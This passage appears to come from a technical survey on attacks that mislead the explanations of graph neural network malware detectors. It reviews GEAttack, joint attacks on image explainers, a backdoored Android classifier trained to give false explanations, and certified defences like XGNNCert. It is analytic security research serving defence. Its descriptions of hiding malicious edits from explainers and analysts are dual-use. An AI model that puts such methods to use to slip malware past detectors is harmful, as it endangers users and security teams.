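| Attack | CiteSeer: top 5 | CiteSeer: top 15 | Cora: top 5 | Cora: top 15 | ACM: top 5 | ACM: top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 38 | 64 | 26 | 55 | 23 | 34 |
| FGA-T | 49 | 75 | 35 | 73 | 31 | 38 |
| Nettack | 38 | 66 | 27 | 64 | 33 | 44 |
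| GEAttack | 35 | 64 | 24 | 65 | 21 | 38 |

An analyst who read all 15 top-ranked edges would still see most of the edges GEAttack added on CiteSeer and Cora, and more than a third of them on ACM. The attack mainly moves them down the list. On ACM, the share in the top 5 was 21%, clearly below Nettack's 33%. On CiteSeer and Cora, GEAttack's advantage in the top 5 was only three or four points, while results varied by about seven points between runs (assuming that the published standard deviations are fractions). In the top 15 on Cora, Nettack hid its edges slightly better, although it isn't designed to hide them.

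Random edges were the best hidden in the top 15 on all three datasets, though only marginally on CiteSeer. Fan, Jin and colleagues explain that random edges have little influence on the verdict, so the explainer is less likely to mark them. In the top 5, GEAttack's edges were better hidden than random ones. Overall, GEAttack's edges were about as inconspicuous as random edges, even though they always changed the verdict and random edges failed to do so more than a third of the time.

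The results for random edges also cast doubt on the earlier finding that GNNExplainer exposes tampering. On CiteSeer, GNNExplainer placed 64% of the random edges in its top 15, almost the same share as for Nettack's edges. A CiteSeer paper has about 3.5 links on average, so a two-layer network may use only a few dozen edges to classify it. A list of 15 would then include many added edges by chance. ACM papers have about 8.7 links, and every attack's edges were harder to find in that dataset. The experiment would have needed an explainer that ranks edges at random to measure how many added edges reach the top 15 by chance.

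A simpler way of hiding the added edges failed. Fan, Jin and colleagues ran GNNExplainer first, then barred FGA-T from linking to any node in the explanation. On CiteSeer, 74% of the added edges still reached the top 15, compared with 75% without this restriction. The explanation of the old graph is evidently a poor guide to how the explainer will rank new edges, so GEAttack has to simulate the explainer after each addition.

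Fan, Jin and colleagues also tested GEAttack against PGExplainer on CiteSeer. The attack succeeded 99% of the time, and 29% of its edges reached the top 15. Random edges were again slightly better hidden, with 27% reaching the top 15. But PGExplainer was already poor at detecting added edges, finding only about 40% of those from Nettack and FGA-T. The researchers tailored the attack to each explainer and don't report whether one explainer could detect edges that the other missed.

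### The same attack on images

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that joint attacks work on image classifiers. Its white-box attack changes an image imperceptibly so that the classifier chooses the wrong class while the explanation stays close to that of the original image. The attack was tested on the networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each.

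The four explainers were plain gradients, CAM, a trained network called RTS, and MASK, which learns a mask for each image much as GNNExplainer does for a graph. The attack succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. To measure how well it stayed hidden, Zhang, Wang and colleagues divided the area that both explanations marked by the area that at least one of them marked. This ratio averaged above 0.5 for every explainer and above 0.9 for RTS. An ordinary attack changed the explanations enough for a person to spot the altered images easily, which supports the original hope as long as the attacker ignores the explainer. The joint attack also worked on a system that screens photographs for skin cancer.

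These attacks stayed hidden far more completely than those in the graph experiments, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The form of the explanation is probably one reason. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, note that a map of important pixels shows which parts of an image mattered but not how the model used them. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, a map that highlights the animal's face looks reasonable for either answer. In a graph, by contrast, the attacker has to keep particular edges off the explanation's list of important edges.

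Another reason is that an image attack can spread its effect over every pixel. Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyze this for Integrated Gradients, whose scores $m_i$ always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for an empty baseline. If the attack changes the input from $x$ to $x^*$, it follows that

$$f(x^*) - f(x) \;\le\; \sum_i \big|m_i(x^*) - m_i(x)\big|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the wrong class. Raising that probability by 0.7 must therefore change the scores by at least 0.7 in total. Spread over the 50,176 pixels of a test image, this is an average of 0.000014 per pixel, which nobody would notice. Around a node with 20 edges, it would be 0.035 per edge. Graph attackers thus have less room to hide, at least from this explainer.

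In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose both the wrong class for the classifier to predict and a random patch for the explainer to mark. The attack again succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the explanations resembled the chosen patch more than the original explanation. They conclude that each explainer captures only one aspect of the classifier's behavior, so an attacker can steer the classifier and the explainer almost separately. This is stronger evidence than the graph experiments that the explanations are unfaithful, although the edit might also have made the classifier rely on the patch.

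Images that fooled one explainer rarely fooled another. For example, an attack designed for plain gradients changed CAM's explanation about as much as an ordinary attack did. A defender could therefore run several explainers, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could then target them all at once.

### From research papers to malware

GEAttack only partly hides the edges it adds, and the attacker knows which explainer it has to fool. Its classifier labels single nodes, whereas a malware detector labels the whole graph. Call graphs are so large that a random list of 15 calls would hardly ever include an added one. The explainer would have to rank the added call as important, and the experiments on research papers don't show how often it would. The attacker would also have to produce a working program. Fan, Jin and colleagues left out added nodes and changed features, both of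 which attacks on malware detectors use.

Tampering is also harder to recognize in malware. Someone maintaining a citation network can check whether one paper really cites another. In malware, the attacker wrote every call, so an added call is as much a part of the program as the others. The analyst would have to notice that the "harmless" verdict depends on code that serves no purpose.

The explainer may not point to such code, because a detector can classify a program as harmless for lack of evidence against it. In the toy program, adding nine unlinked blocks lowered the probability of malware to 0.31, so the probability of "harmless" was 0.69. Blocking the messages on every link raises the latter above 0.999. The smallest mask that preserves the classification therefore keeps no links, and GNNExplainer would highlight nothing useful, even though the attacker did nothing to mislead the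 explainer. Warnecke and colleagues met a similar problem with harmless files. Classifying research papers by topic doesn't have this asymmetry, because each topic has its own positive evidence.

Counterfactual explainers, which look for a small change that reverses the verdict, may suit this task better. According to *ATEX-CF*, they mainly delete edges, while evasion attacks often add them. Deleting the added edge that changed the verdict would restore the malware verdict and so identify the attacker's edit. In the toy program, the explainer would have to delete blocks instead of edges.

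All of this assumes that somebody asks for an explanation. Fan, Jin and colleagues describe an inspector who already suspects that a prediction is wrong, but a file that a detector judges harmless normally raises no alert. Vadillo and colleagues argue that when people can't review each decision, as in large-scale content filtering, explanations have no practical use and the attacker only has to change the verdict. Most files that pass a malware detector also go unreviewed, so an ordinary evasion attack is enough unless the defender checks harmless verdicts too, for example by auditing a sample or re-examining old files after a breach.

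## Has anyone misled the explainer of a malware detector?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have edited working malware so that a GNN explainer points to the wrong part of the program. GEAttack and the two explanation attacks from 2024 used other kinds of graphs, such as those of molecules and research papers, while MalGuise and *PhantomCall* produced working malware but didn't involve explainers. In April 2026, Wheeler and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found little that combined graph-based malware detection, explainability and attacks. Their own attack combines all three, but it uses explanations to change the detector's verdict and isn't designed to mislead the explainer.

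The closest evidence comes from detectors that take lists of features as input instead of graphs. It includes two attempts to mislead an explainer by editing only the input, one successful attack that altered the classifier, and a study of how explanations change when an attacker tries to change only the detector's verdict.

### Editing only the input

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, report an attack on gradient-based explainers that needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals. They tested it on three security datasets. One version misleads both the classifier and the explainer, and the other misleads only the explainer. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, report that the second version succeeded for at least 97.5% of 1,000 samples from Drebin, an Android malware collection.

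Mia and Pritom tried to reproduce this result on other data. Their malware dataset had 140,849 harmless and 75,503 malicious samples, each described by 29 features after processing. The classifier was a small neural network with an accuracy of 95.6%. They counted an attack as successful if the verdict stayed the same and the explanation came very close to one chosen in advance. The 50 attempts on the malware dataset took 22 hours, and all of them failed. The attack also failed every time on phishing and network intrusion data, but it succeeded in 8% of attempts on data about fraudulent online shops. Even there, it gave fractional values to features that must be whole numbers, such as the length of a domain name.

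An attack that works 97.5% of the time would almost never fail 50 times in a row, so the two tests must differ in some important way. Kuppa and Le-Khac published no code, so Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the attack from its description, perhaps imperfectly. Drebin also represents an app with far more features, which gives an attacker more to change. The target may have mattered too, because making an explanation match a particular list should be harder than making it stop pointing at the malicious code, which is all a malware author needs.

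The other input attack that Mia and Pritom tested tries to change SHAP's explanations with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes, keeps the best and repeats. In their malware example, the classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the attack mainly aimed to make a feature called Subsystem look unimportant. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and its rank correlation with the original was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

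That correlation alone would be weak evidence of failure. With 29 features, swapping the most important with the twelfth would still leave a correlation of 0.94, although an analyst would see a very different explanation. But Mia and Pritom report that mainly the lower-ranked features moved, and only by swapping ranks with their neighbors.

The failure has a simple cause, at least in this example. In the usual version of SHAP for a linear model, the score of feature $i$ is

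$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value in this file and $\bar{x}_i$ its average value. The score depends on no other feature. Subsystem is a category, and the attack could change only numerical features, so it couldn't have lowered Subsystem's score at all. In a GNN, by contrast, one added edge can change the importance of edges that the attacker never touched. The failures of these two attacks are therefore poor evidence that GNN explainers would resist an attack.

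Mia and Pritom also tested four attacks that change the model, its outputs or the reference data that the explainer uses. These were much more successful at hiding a chosen feature, but each needs access that a malware author normally doesn't have.

### A classifier trained to give false explanations

The clearest successful attack on a malware detector's explanations also required access to the model. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) altered an Android malware classifier so that it classified malware as harmless and its explanations listed harmless features. Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), presents the same experiment as a dual attack.

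The method is a backdoor, a hidden behavior trained into a model and set off by a particular mark in the input, called the trigger. The trigger here was ten web addresses that were rare in the training data. The classifier uses Drebin's features, which include any web address found in an app, even if the app never contacts it. Noppel and colleagues therefore argue that adding addresses wouldn't interfere with the malware, but they didn't test this by running edited apps.

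They started with an ordinary neural network and trained it further on a mixture of apps with and without the trigger. For each app $x$, the training reduced the loss

$$L(x) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{verdict}}(x) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x),\, r_x\big)$$

The first term is large when the network gives a verdict the attacker doesn't want. In the second term, $h(x)$ is the explanation, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between them. $\lambda$ balances the two terms. For apps without the trigger, the attacker wants the correct verdict and the original network's explanation, so that nobody notices the change. For malware with the trigger, the attacker wants the verdict "harmless" and an explanation that lists the ten features most common in harmless apps. One network can do all of this because many settings of its weights produce the same verdicts but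 different gradients, and the explainer in this experiment uses plain gradients.

The dataset contained 129,728 apps, including 12,735 malicious ones. The network was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The figures for the altered network are averages over ten runs.

| Measure | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score without trigger | 0.679 | 0.672 |
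| Precision without trigger | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall without trigger | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| Recall with trigger | 0.702 | 0.000 |
| Top ten features shared with the original explanation, without trigger | – | 88% |
| Top ten features shared with the attacker's list, with trigger | – | 99.9% |

When malware carried the trigger, the altered network missed all of it, and the explanations almost always listed exactly the ten features the attacker had chosen. For one malicious app, the original top ten features included the permission to draw over other apps, a call that looks up the phone's location and a call that runs other programs. Adding the trigger replaced these with features such as internet access and an entry in the app launcher. Warnecke and colleagues had found that a similar detector treats both as signs of a harmless app.

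The fourth row of the table shows that the ten addresses had no effect on their own, since the original network detected 70% of the malware with or without them. The attack works only for someone who controls the training or can replace the finished model. Noppel and colleagues mention outside platforms that customers hire to train their models, and intruders who replace a model already in use. A malware author would need help from someone with that access.

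A careful buyer might also notice the change. The F1 score is nearly the same, but it hides a shift towards more alarms. For every 100 malicious apps in the test, the original network raised roughly 36 false alarms and the altered one about 60. (Noppel and colleagues write that the altered network favors harmless verdicts, but for apps without the trigger their figures show the opposite.)

The false explanations could also reveal the attack. Every app with the trigger gets the same ten features, and an analyst who reviews several such apps may find the repetition odd. Melis and colleagues found that plain gradients can assign importance to features that an app doesn't have, so the list may name a permission that the app never requests, which an analyst could discover by looking at the app.

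The experiment covers only one explainer and no graphs. In tests on images, Noppel found that a model trained to fool one explainer usually didn't fool others, although training a model to fool three at once worked. No such test exists for GNNExplainer or CFGExplainer on malware.

### How explanations drift when an attacker aims at the verdict

An attacker trying only to change the detector's verdict may also change the explanation. Rajhans and Khawarev measured this side effect in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026) on four security datasets, none of which contains malware files or graphs.

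| Dataset | Content | Records used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Web addresses | 10,000 | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network traffic | 82,332 | 43 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Traffic from connected devices | 40,000 | 10 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Encrypted web traffic | 20,000 | 83 |

The classifiers were a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked the neural network with two white-box methods, FGSM and PGD, which use its gradients. Trees have no useful gradients, so they attacked the tree models with three black-box methods: ZOO, which estimates gradients from many small changes to the input, Square Attack, which searches at random, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels. Each method could shift every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They used SHAP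 to explain the classifiers' predictions.

They summarize the results in an Explainability Stability Index:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift allowed, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 0.3, and $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ is the drift, the average change in a feature's SHAP score. The index ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 for XGBoost and from 0.14 to 0.29 for the random forest. These values look alarming on a scale from 0 to 1.

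However, the index measures how early the drift occurs, not how large it is. It divides the drift by its own final value, so doubling every change in the explanations would leave the index the same. If the drift grows in a straight line as the allowed shift increases, the index is 0.5. If the drift reaches its full size at the first step and stays there, the index is about 0.06, the lowest value possible with the ten step sizes that Rajhans and Khawarev used. XGBoost's lowest result therefore means that its explanations changed about as much after a shift of 0.03 standard deviations as after one of 0.3, but that change could have been large or small. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index is relative and advise against using it to compare the size of the drift in different models.

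The study also didn't require the verdict to stay the same. Square Attack reduced XGBoost's accuracy on phishing addresses to an average of 36% over the range of shifts, and when a verdict changes, a faithful explanation should change too. ZOO is a better test of what happens when the verdict doesn't change. It left XGBoost's accuracy on the same data at 98%, almost the same as before the attack, yet the explanations still drifted. But ZOO failed to lower accuracy because XGBoost's output doesn't respond to very small changes, so the method ended up adding something close to random noise. The ZOO results are therefore evidence that explanations can move without any skill on the attacker's part, as when random edits to molecules displaced a third of GNNExplainer's edges.

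For the neural network, the drift grew steadily with the size of the shift and occurred mostly in a few features, mainly those to which the network's output was most sensitive. Some of the drift may come from SHAP, which estimates its scores for neural networks from random samples. Warnecke and colleagues got different top features when they reran it on unchanged files.

The edits are also unrealistic, because the features of the phishing data take only two or three values, such as yes and no. If half of the addresses have a feature, its standard deviation is 0.5, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations turns a 0 into 0.15, which no real web address could have.

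### The evidence side by side

The table lists the main studies according to what a direct test on malware would need.

| Study | Malware | Graphs | Explainer tested | Only the input edited | Verdict kept | Program still ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No programs |
| Li, Geisler and colleagues (GXAttack) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost always | No programs |
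| Fan, Jin and colleagues (GEAttack) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No programs |
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at random | Yes | Not checked |
| Ling and colleagues (MalGuise) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, for most files |
| *PhantomCall* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, for most files |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Yes | Graph turned into a sequence | Only as a guide | Yes | No | No program built |
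| Mia and Pritom | Yes | No | Yes | In two of six attacks | Yes | No program built |
| Noppel and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Argued, not tested |
| Rajhans and Khawarev | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not required | No programs |

No study meets every condition. Shokouhinejad and colleagues come closest, but they made their changes at random.

This gap in the research does not show that these explainers are safe. Explainers of GNNs have failed under attack on every kind of graph that researchers have tried, and a malware detector's GNN is not an obvious exception. But programs differ from the benchmark graphs in several ways, some of which make an attack harder.

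### Which differences help the attacker and which the defender

Malware must still work after an attacker edits it, which helps the defender. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) points out that arbitrary changes break a program but not an image. GXAttack can delete any edge within its budget, but in the toy program, deleting any of the eight jumps would change what the program does in at least some circumstances. Without the jump from B1 to B6, for example, the program would no longer exit properly when a folder is empty. Adding a jump can also change the program's behavior, unless the program never takes that jump.

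Warnecke and colleagues add that many features in security are discrete. An attack on an image can change each pixel by an invisible amount, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so even the smallest change is large. The same is true of edges in a graph.

These restrictions may not weaken explanation attacks much, because some published attacks already obey similar rules. Li, Pang and colleagues required every edge of the original explanation to stay in the graph, and GEAttack only adds edges. GXAttack would lose more of its options. No study has measured how much damage each attack could do if limited to changes that keep the program working.

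The freedom to add code helps the attacker. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), adding useless material to a file can change almost any feature that static analysis collects, but reducing a feature, such as the number of imported functions, is often much harder. Noppel and Wressnegger list imperceptibility among the usual constraints on attacks that edit the input. That constraint makes sense for a photograph that a person will look at, but much less for a call graph that nobody reads in full. The small edit budgets in the experiments on benchmark graphs could therefore understate what a malware author can do.

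The comparison has to account for graph size, though. An average call graph has 58,000 calls, so an attacker who adds 1% adds 580. This is far more than the two edges allowed on a molecule, but a much smaller share of the graph. Added code can also expose the attacker if the explainer marks it.

A malware analyst can check an explanation against the program itself, which helps the defender. The analyst can read the marked code, or run the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. For example, running the toy program on a folder of test documents would reveal the encryption, whatever the explainer had marked. With most benchmark graphs, researchers can judge an explanation only by a planted pattern or by the classifier's own output.

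This check is better at exposing a wrong mark than a missing one, because finding malicious code that the explainer left out may require reading the rest of the program. Running the file can also fail, since malware can change its behavior while an analysis system is observing it, as *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) discusses. The check also takes up the time that the explanation was supposed to save. Finally, it shows what the program does but not what the classifier used, so an analyst may not be able to tell a manipulated explanation from a faithful one of a bad detector.

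Attackers also have a harder engineering task than defenders. *How to Train your Antivirus* notes that attackers must produce working programs, while defenders hardening a classifier can work with features that correspond to realistic changes. The same should apply to defenders measuring how easily an explainer's output can be changed, so they could test many more variants than an attacker could build.

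Attackers are also hindered when they don't know the system they are attacking. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* found that programs edited to evade one detector were generally less effective against others. An explanation attack depends on both the detector and the explainer. Li, Pang and colleagues showed that edits can carry over from one explainer to another, but they used the same classifier throughout. An attacker who has to guess both would probably do worse.

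### When a false explanation of a correct verdict would pay

A malware author gains most from the verdict "harmless", because the file then runs and usually nobody investigates. Melis and colleagues describe a wrong verdict combined with a compromised explanation as the worst case for the defender. Noppel and colleagues add that the new explanation should name harmless features. In image classification, an attacker may want to keep the original explanation so that nothing looks unusual. They see no point in this for malware, because listing malicious features beside the verdict "harmless" would draw attention.

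If the detector still labels the program "malware", a false explanation helps the attacker only when a person decides how to respond. Mia and Pritom describe one such person, an analyst who wants a convincing explanation before acting on an alert. A false explanation doesn't help against a product that automatically blocks every file above the alarm threshold.

The benefit to an attacker of misleading the explainer depends on how many alerts analysts review and how often false explanations lead them to dismiss real malware. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector correctly flags 100 malicious files, blocks 40 automatically and sends 60 to analysts. With unmanipulated explanations, the analysts wrongly dismiss 5% of those alerts, or three files. If manipulated explanations raised this to 30%, the analysts would dismiss 18, so the attack would get 15 more files through. An evasion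 attack as effective as the one in *PhantomCall* would get more than 80 of the 100 files past the detector. The explanation attack would therefore appeal mainly to someone who can't change the detector's verdict. Nobody has measured how often analysts dismiss malware because of a manipulated explanation, so the real benefit could be much smaller or larger.

One finding suggests that the effect of a misleading explanation could be small. Mia and Pritom cite research in which users relied more on a model's accuracy than on its explanations, and they conclude that users will trust a manipulated explanation along with the verdict. But when the verdict is correct, an analyst who trusts the detector will block the file even if the explanation is unconvincing. Analysts are also less likely to dismiss an alert quickly if they investigate it themselves, as the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues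 interviewed expected to do.

A false explanation can also help the attacker when the analyst doesn't dismiss the alert. It can delay the response, which matters if the malware is already running on a victim's computer. It can also lead to an incomplete cleanup if the analyst finds one harmful function and overlooks another. Even an explanation that looks like noise may help the attacker, since Noppel suggests that an analyst might conclude that the explainer has failed and leave the file out of the analysis. In each case, the attacker benefits only if the analyst relies on the explanation instead of checking the program.

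## Which defences keep explanations stable, and what do they guarantee?

GNN explainers have both empirical and certified defences. An empirical defence is supported only by tests, so an untried attack may still break it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no edit within a stated budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. The certified defence XGNNCert resists the published attack far better than one empirical defence, but its proof does not cover the edits that malware authors find easiest to make.

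### Explainers designed for noisy graphs

GNNExplainer fits a new mask to every graph, so the mask can pick up accidents of that one graph. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, try to avoid this with RCExplainer, which bases its explanations on rules that the classifier applies to many graphs. In many GNNs, flat boundaries divide the possible graph summaries into regions, and all graphs in a region get the same verdict. RCExplainer estimates regions that each cover many training graphs, then trains a small network to mark edges by minimizing

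$$L = \lambda L_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{opp}} + \beta R_{\text{size}} + \mu R_{\text{entropy}}$$

$L_{\text{same}}$ is small when the marked edges alone keep the graph in its region, and $L_{\text{opp}}$ is small when removing them moves the rest of the graph across a boundary. The other two terms penalize long explanations and undecided scores, as in GNNExplainer.

Bajaj and colleagues changed features and edges at random, kept the graphs whose classification stayed the same, and compared the explanations. RCExplainer's explanations changed least on all three datasets, although PGExplainer did about as well on one of them, a set of molecules. They didn't test edits chosen by an attacker.

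Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *V-InFoR*, first measured how much edits damage explanations. Across six explainers on artificial graphs, randomly flipping 20% of the edges without changing the verdict lowered explanation quality by an average of 31%. An attack that changed the verdict by flipping at most 10% of the edges lowered it by 41%. Their explainer, also called V-InFoR, should ignore edits that don't change the verdict and mark those that do, which would expose a joint attack.

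To filter out small edits, V-InFoR doesn't use the graph's own node values directly. It draws values from a distribution that it has learned from many graphs, then looks for the subgraph $G_S$ that minimizes

$$-MI(\hat{y}, G_S) + \beta\, MI(G, G_S)$$

The first term rewards information about the verdict $\hat{y}$, and the second penalizes information about the rest of the graph $G$. V-InFoR doesn't fix the subgraph's size or require it to be connected, because an attacker's edits may be scattered. RoHeX, a newer explainer by Lu, Jiao and colleagues, is also designed to handle noise, specifically in graphs with several types of node and edge.

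In 2025, Li, Pang and colleagues wrote that RCExplainer and V-InFoR had both failed against their 2024 attack, but they published figures only for V-InFoR. By changing two edges, the attack displaced between 48% and 84% of the edges in V-InFoR's explanations on five datasets. Some of this may come from V-InFoR's random draws. The same paper reports that between 37% and 77% of GNNExplainer's edges changed between runs on unedited graphs, but gives no such baseline for V-InFoR. In 2024, Li, Pang and colleagues also tried two simpler defences, comparing a graph's structure with the original's and hiding the explainer's loss function, and neither stopped the attack.

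### How XGNNCert works

XGNNCert, which Li, Pang and colleagues proposed in the 2025 paper, classifies and explains many altered copies of a graph and takes a vote. It builds the copies so that each changed edge can affect only one of them:

1. Number the nodes. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking but repeatable number, assigns every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, whether or not an edge joins the pair.
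2. Build $T$ hybrid subgraphs. Number $i$ contains all the nodes and the real edges of group $i$. It also contains every possible edge, real or not, from a selection of other groups, usually 30% of them.
3. Classify each hybrid subgraph. The class with the most votes is the verdict.
4. Run an ordinary explainer on the hybrid subgraphs that voted for this verdict. An edge gets a vote from each one in which its score is among the top 30%. The $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

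The explainer needs the invented edges in step 2. Without them, every real edge would appear in only one nearly empty subgraph and could receive at most one vote. When Li, Pang and colleagues left out the invented edges, only 4% to 10% of the marked edges were correct.

The toy program has 15 pairs of blocks, seven of which are linked. Suppose the hash function divides the pairs into three groups of five, and each hybrid subgraph includes all the pairs from one other group. An attacker links B1 to B3, a pair in group 1.

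| Hybrid subgraph | Real links from its own group | Filled in completely | Effect of the new link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1–B2, B3–B4 | Group 2 | Gains B1–B3 |
| 2 | B2–B3, B5–B6 | Group 3 | None, because it uses nothing from group 1 |
| 3 | B1–B6, B2–B4, B4–B5 | Group 1 | None, because it already contained B1–B3 |

The same reasoning applies to every pair of nodes, so changing $M$ edges alters at most $M$ hybrid subgraphs. This bound holds only if XGNNCert selects the same groups before and after the edit.

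### From votes to a certificate

Suppose that 90 hybrid subgraphs vote on a program, 60 for "malware" and 30 for "harmless". In the worst case, each changed edge turns one vote for "malware" into a vote for "harmless", which narrows the gap by two. After 14 changes, the result is 46 to 44 and the verdict stands. A fifteenth change could produce a tie, which XGNNCert settles in favor of whichever class comes first in its list. If ties go against the current verdict, the number of safe changes is

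$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading class and the runner-up. Here this gives (60 − 30 − 1)/2, rounded down to 14.

The explanation needs a separate calculation. Suppose it contains five edges with 18, 16, 13, 9 and 6 votes, and the top five edges outside it, including absent edges that the attacker could add, have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. To leave only one original edge in the explanation, the attacker must get four outside edges into it. The fourth-highest outside edge, with 2 votes, would then have to overtake the second-highest original edge, with 16. Each change can take one vote from the original edge and give one to the outside edge, so at least two original edges stay as long as the gap of 16 − 2 = 14 votes is greater than $2M$.

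| Original edges certain to stay | Votes compared | Gap | Safe number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 and 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 and 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 and 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 | 18 and 1 | 17 | 8 |

The full certificate is the smaller of the limits for the verdict and the explanation. It holds with certainty, even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Because it covers the verdict as well, it rules out joint attacks within the budget.

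### Results and costs

Li, Pang and colleagues tested XGNNCert on three sets of artificial graphs with planted patterns and two sets of molecules. On SG+House, one of the artificial sets, at least two of the five edges in the correct explanation were guaranteed to remain when an attacker changed an average of 6.2 edges per test graph, so some graphs tolerate fewer changes. The paper's summary of the datasets lists six edges for this pattern instead of five.

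The table shows accuracy without an attack, using PGExplainer, a graph convolutional network and 70 groups. The last two columns show the percentage of explanatory edges that the 2024 attack displaced by changing two edges.

| Dataset | Correct edges: PGExplainer alone | Correct edges: XGNNCert | Correct verdicts: network alone | Correct verdicts: XGNNCert | Displaced: V-InFoR | Displaced: XGNNCert |
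|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 74% | 73% | 92% | 91% | 48% | 7% |
| SG+Diamond | 75% | 73% | 97% | 94% | 73% | 0% |
| SG+Wheel | 63% | 57% | 92% | 90% | 65% | 4% |
| Benzene | 55% | 47% | 76% | 72% | 84% | 1% |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 53% | 37% | 71% | 69% | 63% | 1% |

The defence clearly works against this attack. When there is no attack, it lowered the share of correct edges by 8 and 16 percentage points on the two sets of molecules, although Li, Pang and colleagues write that it doesn't affect the accuracy of explanations in that case. With 50 groups instead of 70, the losses shrink to 6 and 8 points. But fewer groups generally mean a smaller certificate, so a defender has to trade accuracy against protection.

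XGNNCert takes about $T$ times as long as the explainer it uses, although that explainer can process the hybrid subgraphs in parallel. Networks trained only on ordinary graphs misclassified 35% to 65% of the hybrid subgraphs when there were 30 groups, so Li, Pang and colleagues trained theirs on both. A security team would have to retrain its detector and accept the vote as its verdict, because the explanation applies to the vote, not to the old detector's output.

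The certificate on SG+House covers 6.2 changes, a surprisingly large 40% of the 15.6 edges in an average graph. XGNNCert's method of building subgraphs helps explain this. Sixteen edges can fall into at most 16 of the 70 groups, so at least 54 hybrid subgraphs contain no real edges from their own group. These would look the same for any other graph with the same nodes and features. More than three quarters of the votes therefore don't depend on which edges the graph has. This makes the result hard to change, but it casts doubt on how much the explanation reveals about the classifier's use of those edges. Li, Pang and colleagues compared explanations with the planted patterns and didn't measure fidelity.

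### A stable explanation can be consistently wrong

XGNNCert's theorem compares the explanation after an edit with the one before, so it can guarantee that an explanation is stable but not that it is correct. An explainer that always marked the first three edges listed for a program would hardly ever change its answer, but it would be useless. On the Fluoride-Carbonyl molecules, 63% of the marked edges were wrong before any attack, and a certificate would cover those edges as well.

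Guaranteeing that two of five edges will stay also leaves the attacker a lot of freedom, because the certificate doesn't specify which two. The toy program's explanation was B1–B2, B2–B3 and B3–B4. If only one of these edges is guaranteed to stay, the remaining edge could be B1–B2, which shows the analyst a folder listing and a file being opened but no encryption.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, define a guarantee that is closer to faithfulness. A robust counterfactual witness is a part of the graph that is enough to produce the verdict and whose removal changes it, and both properties survive any change to the edges between up to $k$ pairs of nodes. This would suit an analyst who sees only the edited program, because the same witness also explains the original's verdict if the two programs differ by at most $k$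 pairs and the witness contains no edge the attacker added. However, a program with more evidence than its verdict needs may have no small witness, because removing a few edges doesn't change the verdict.

### Why the certificate doesn't fit edited malware

XGNNCert's proof assumes that the attacker changes only edges. Every hybrid subgraph contains all the nodes, so an added function appears in all of them and could change every vote. Editing the instructions inside a block could also change every vote, because it changes the block's features. The certificate therefore doesn't cover *PhantomCall*'s attack, which adds functions, or MalGuise, which changes the contents of blocks.

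The budget is also small and doesn't grow with the graph. With 70 groups and 30% of them filled in, an edge appears in about 22 hybrid subgraphs on average and can't receive more votes than that. The gap in votes between two edges therefore can't be much larger than 22, which limits the certificate for explanations to about ten changed edges. Covering 1% of the calls in an average call graph, or 580 calls, would take nearly 4,000 groups.

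Memory would run out long before that. For an average call graph, filling in 30% of all pairs of functions would add roughly 109 million invented calls to each hybrid subgraph. The graphs used to test XGNNCert averaged only 10 to 21 nodes. The control-flow graph of a single function, with about 12 blocks, is in that range, so XGNNCert might be practical for explaining one function at a time.

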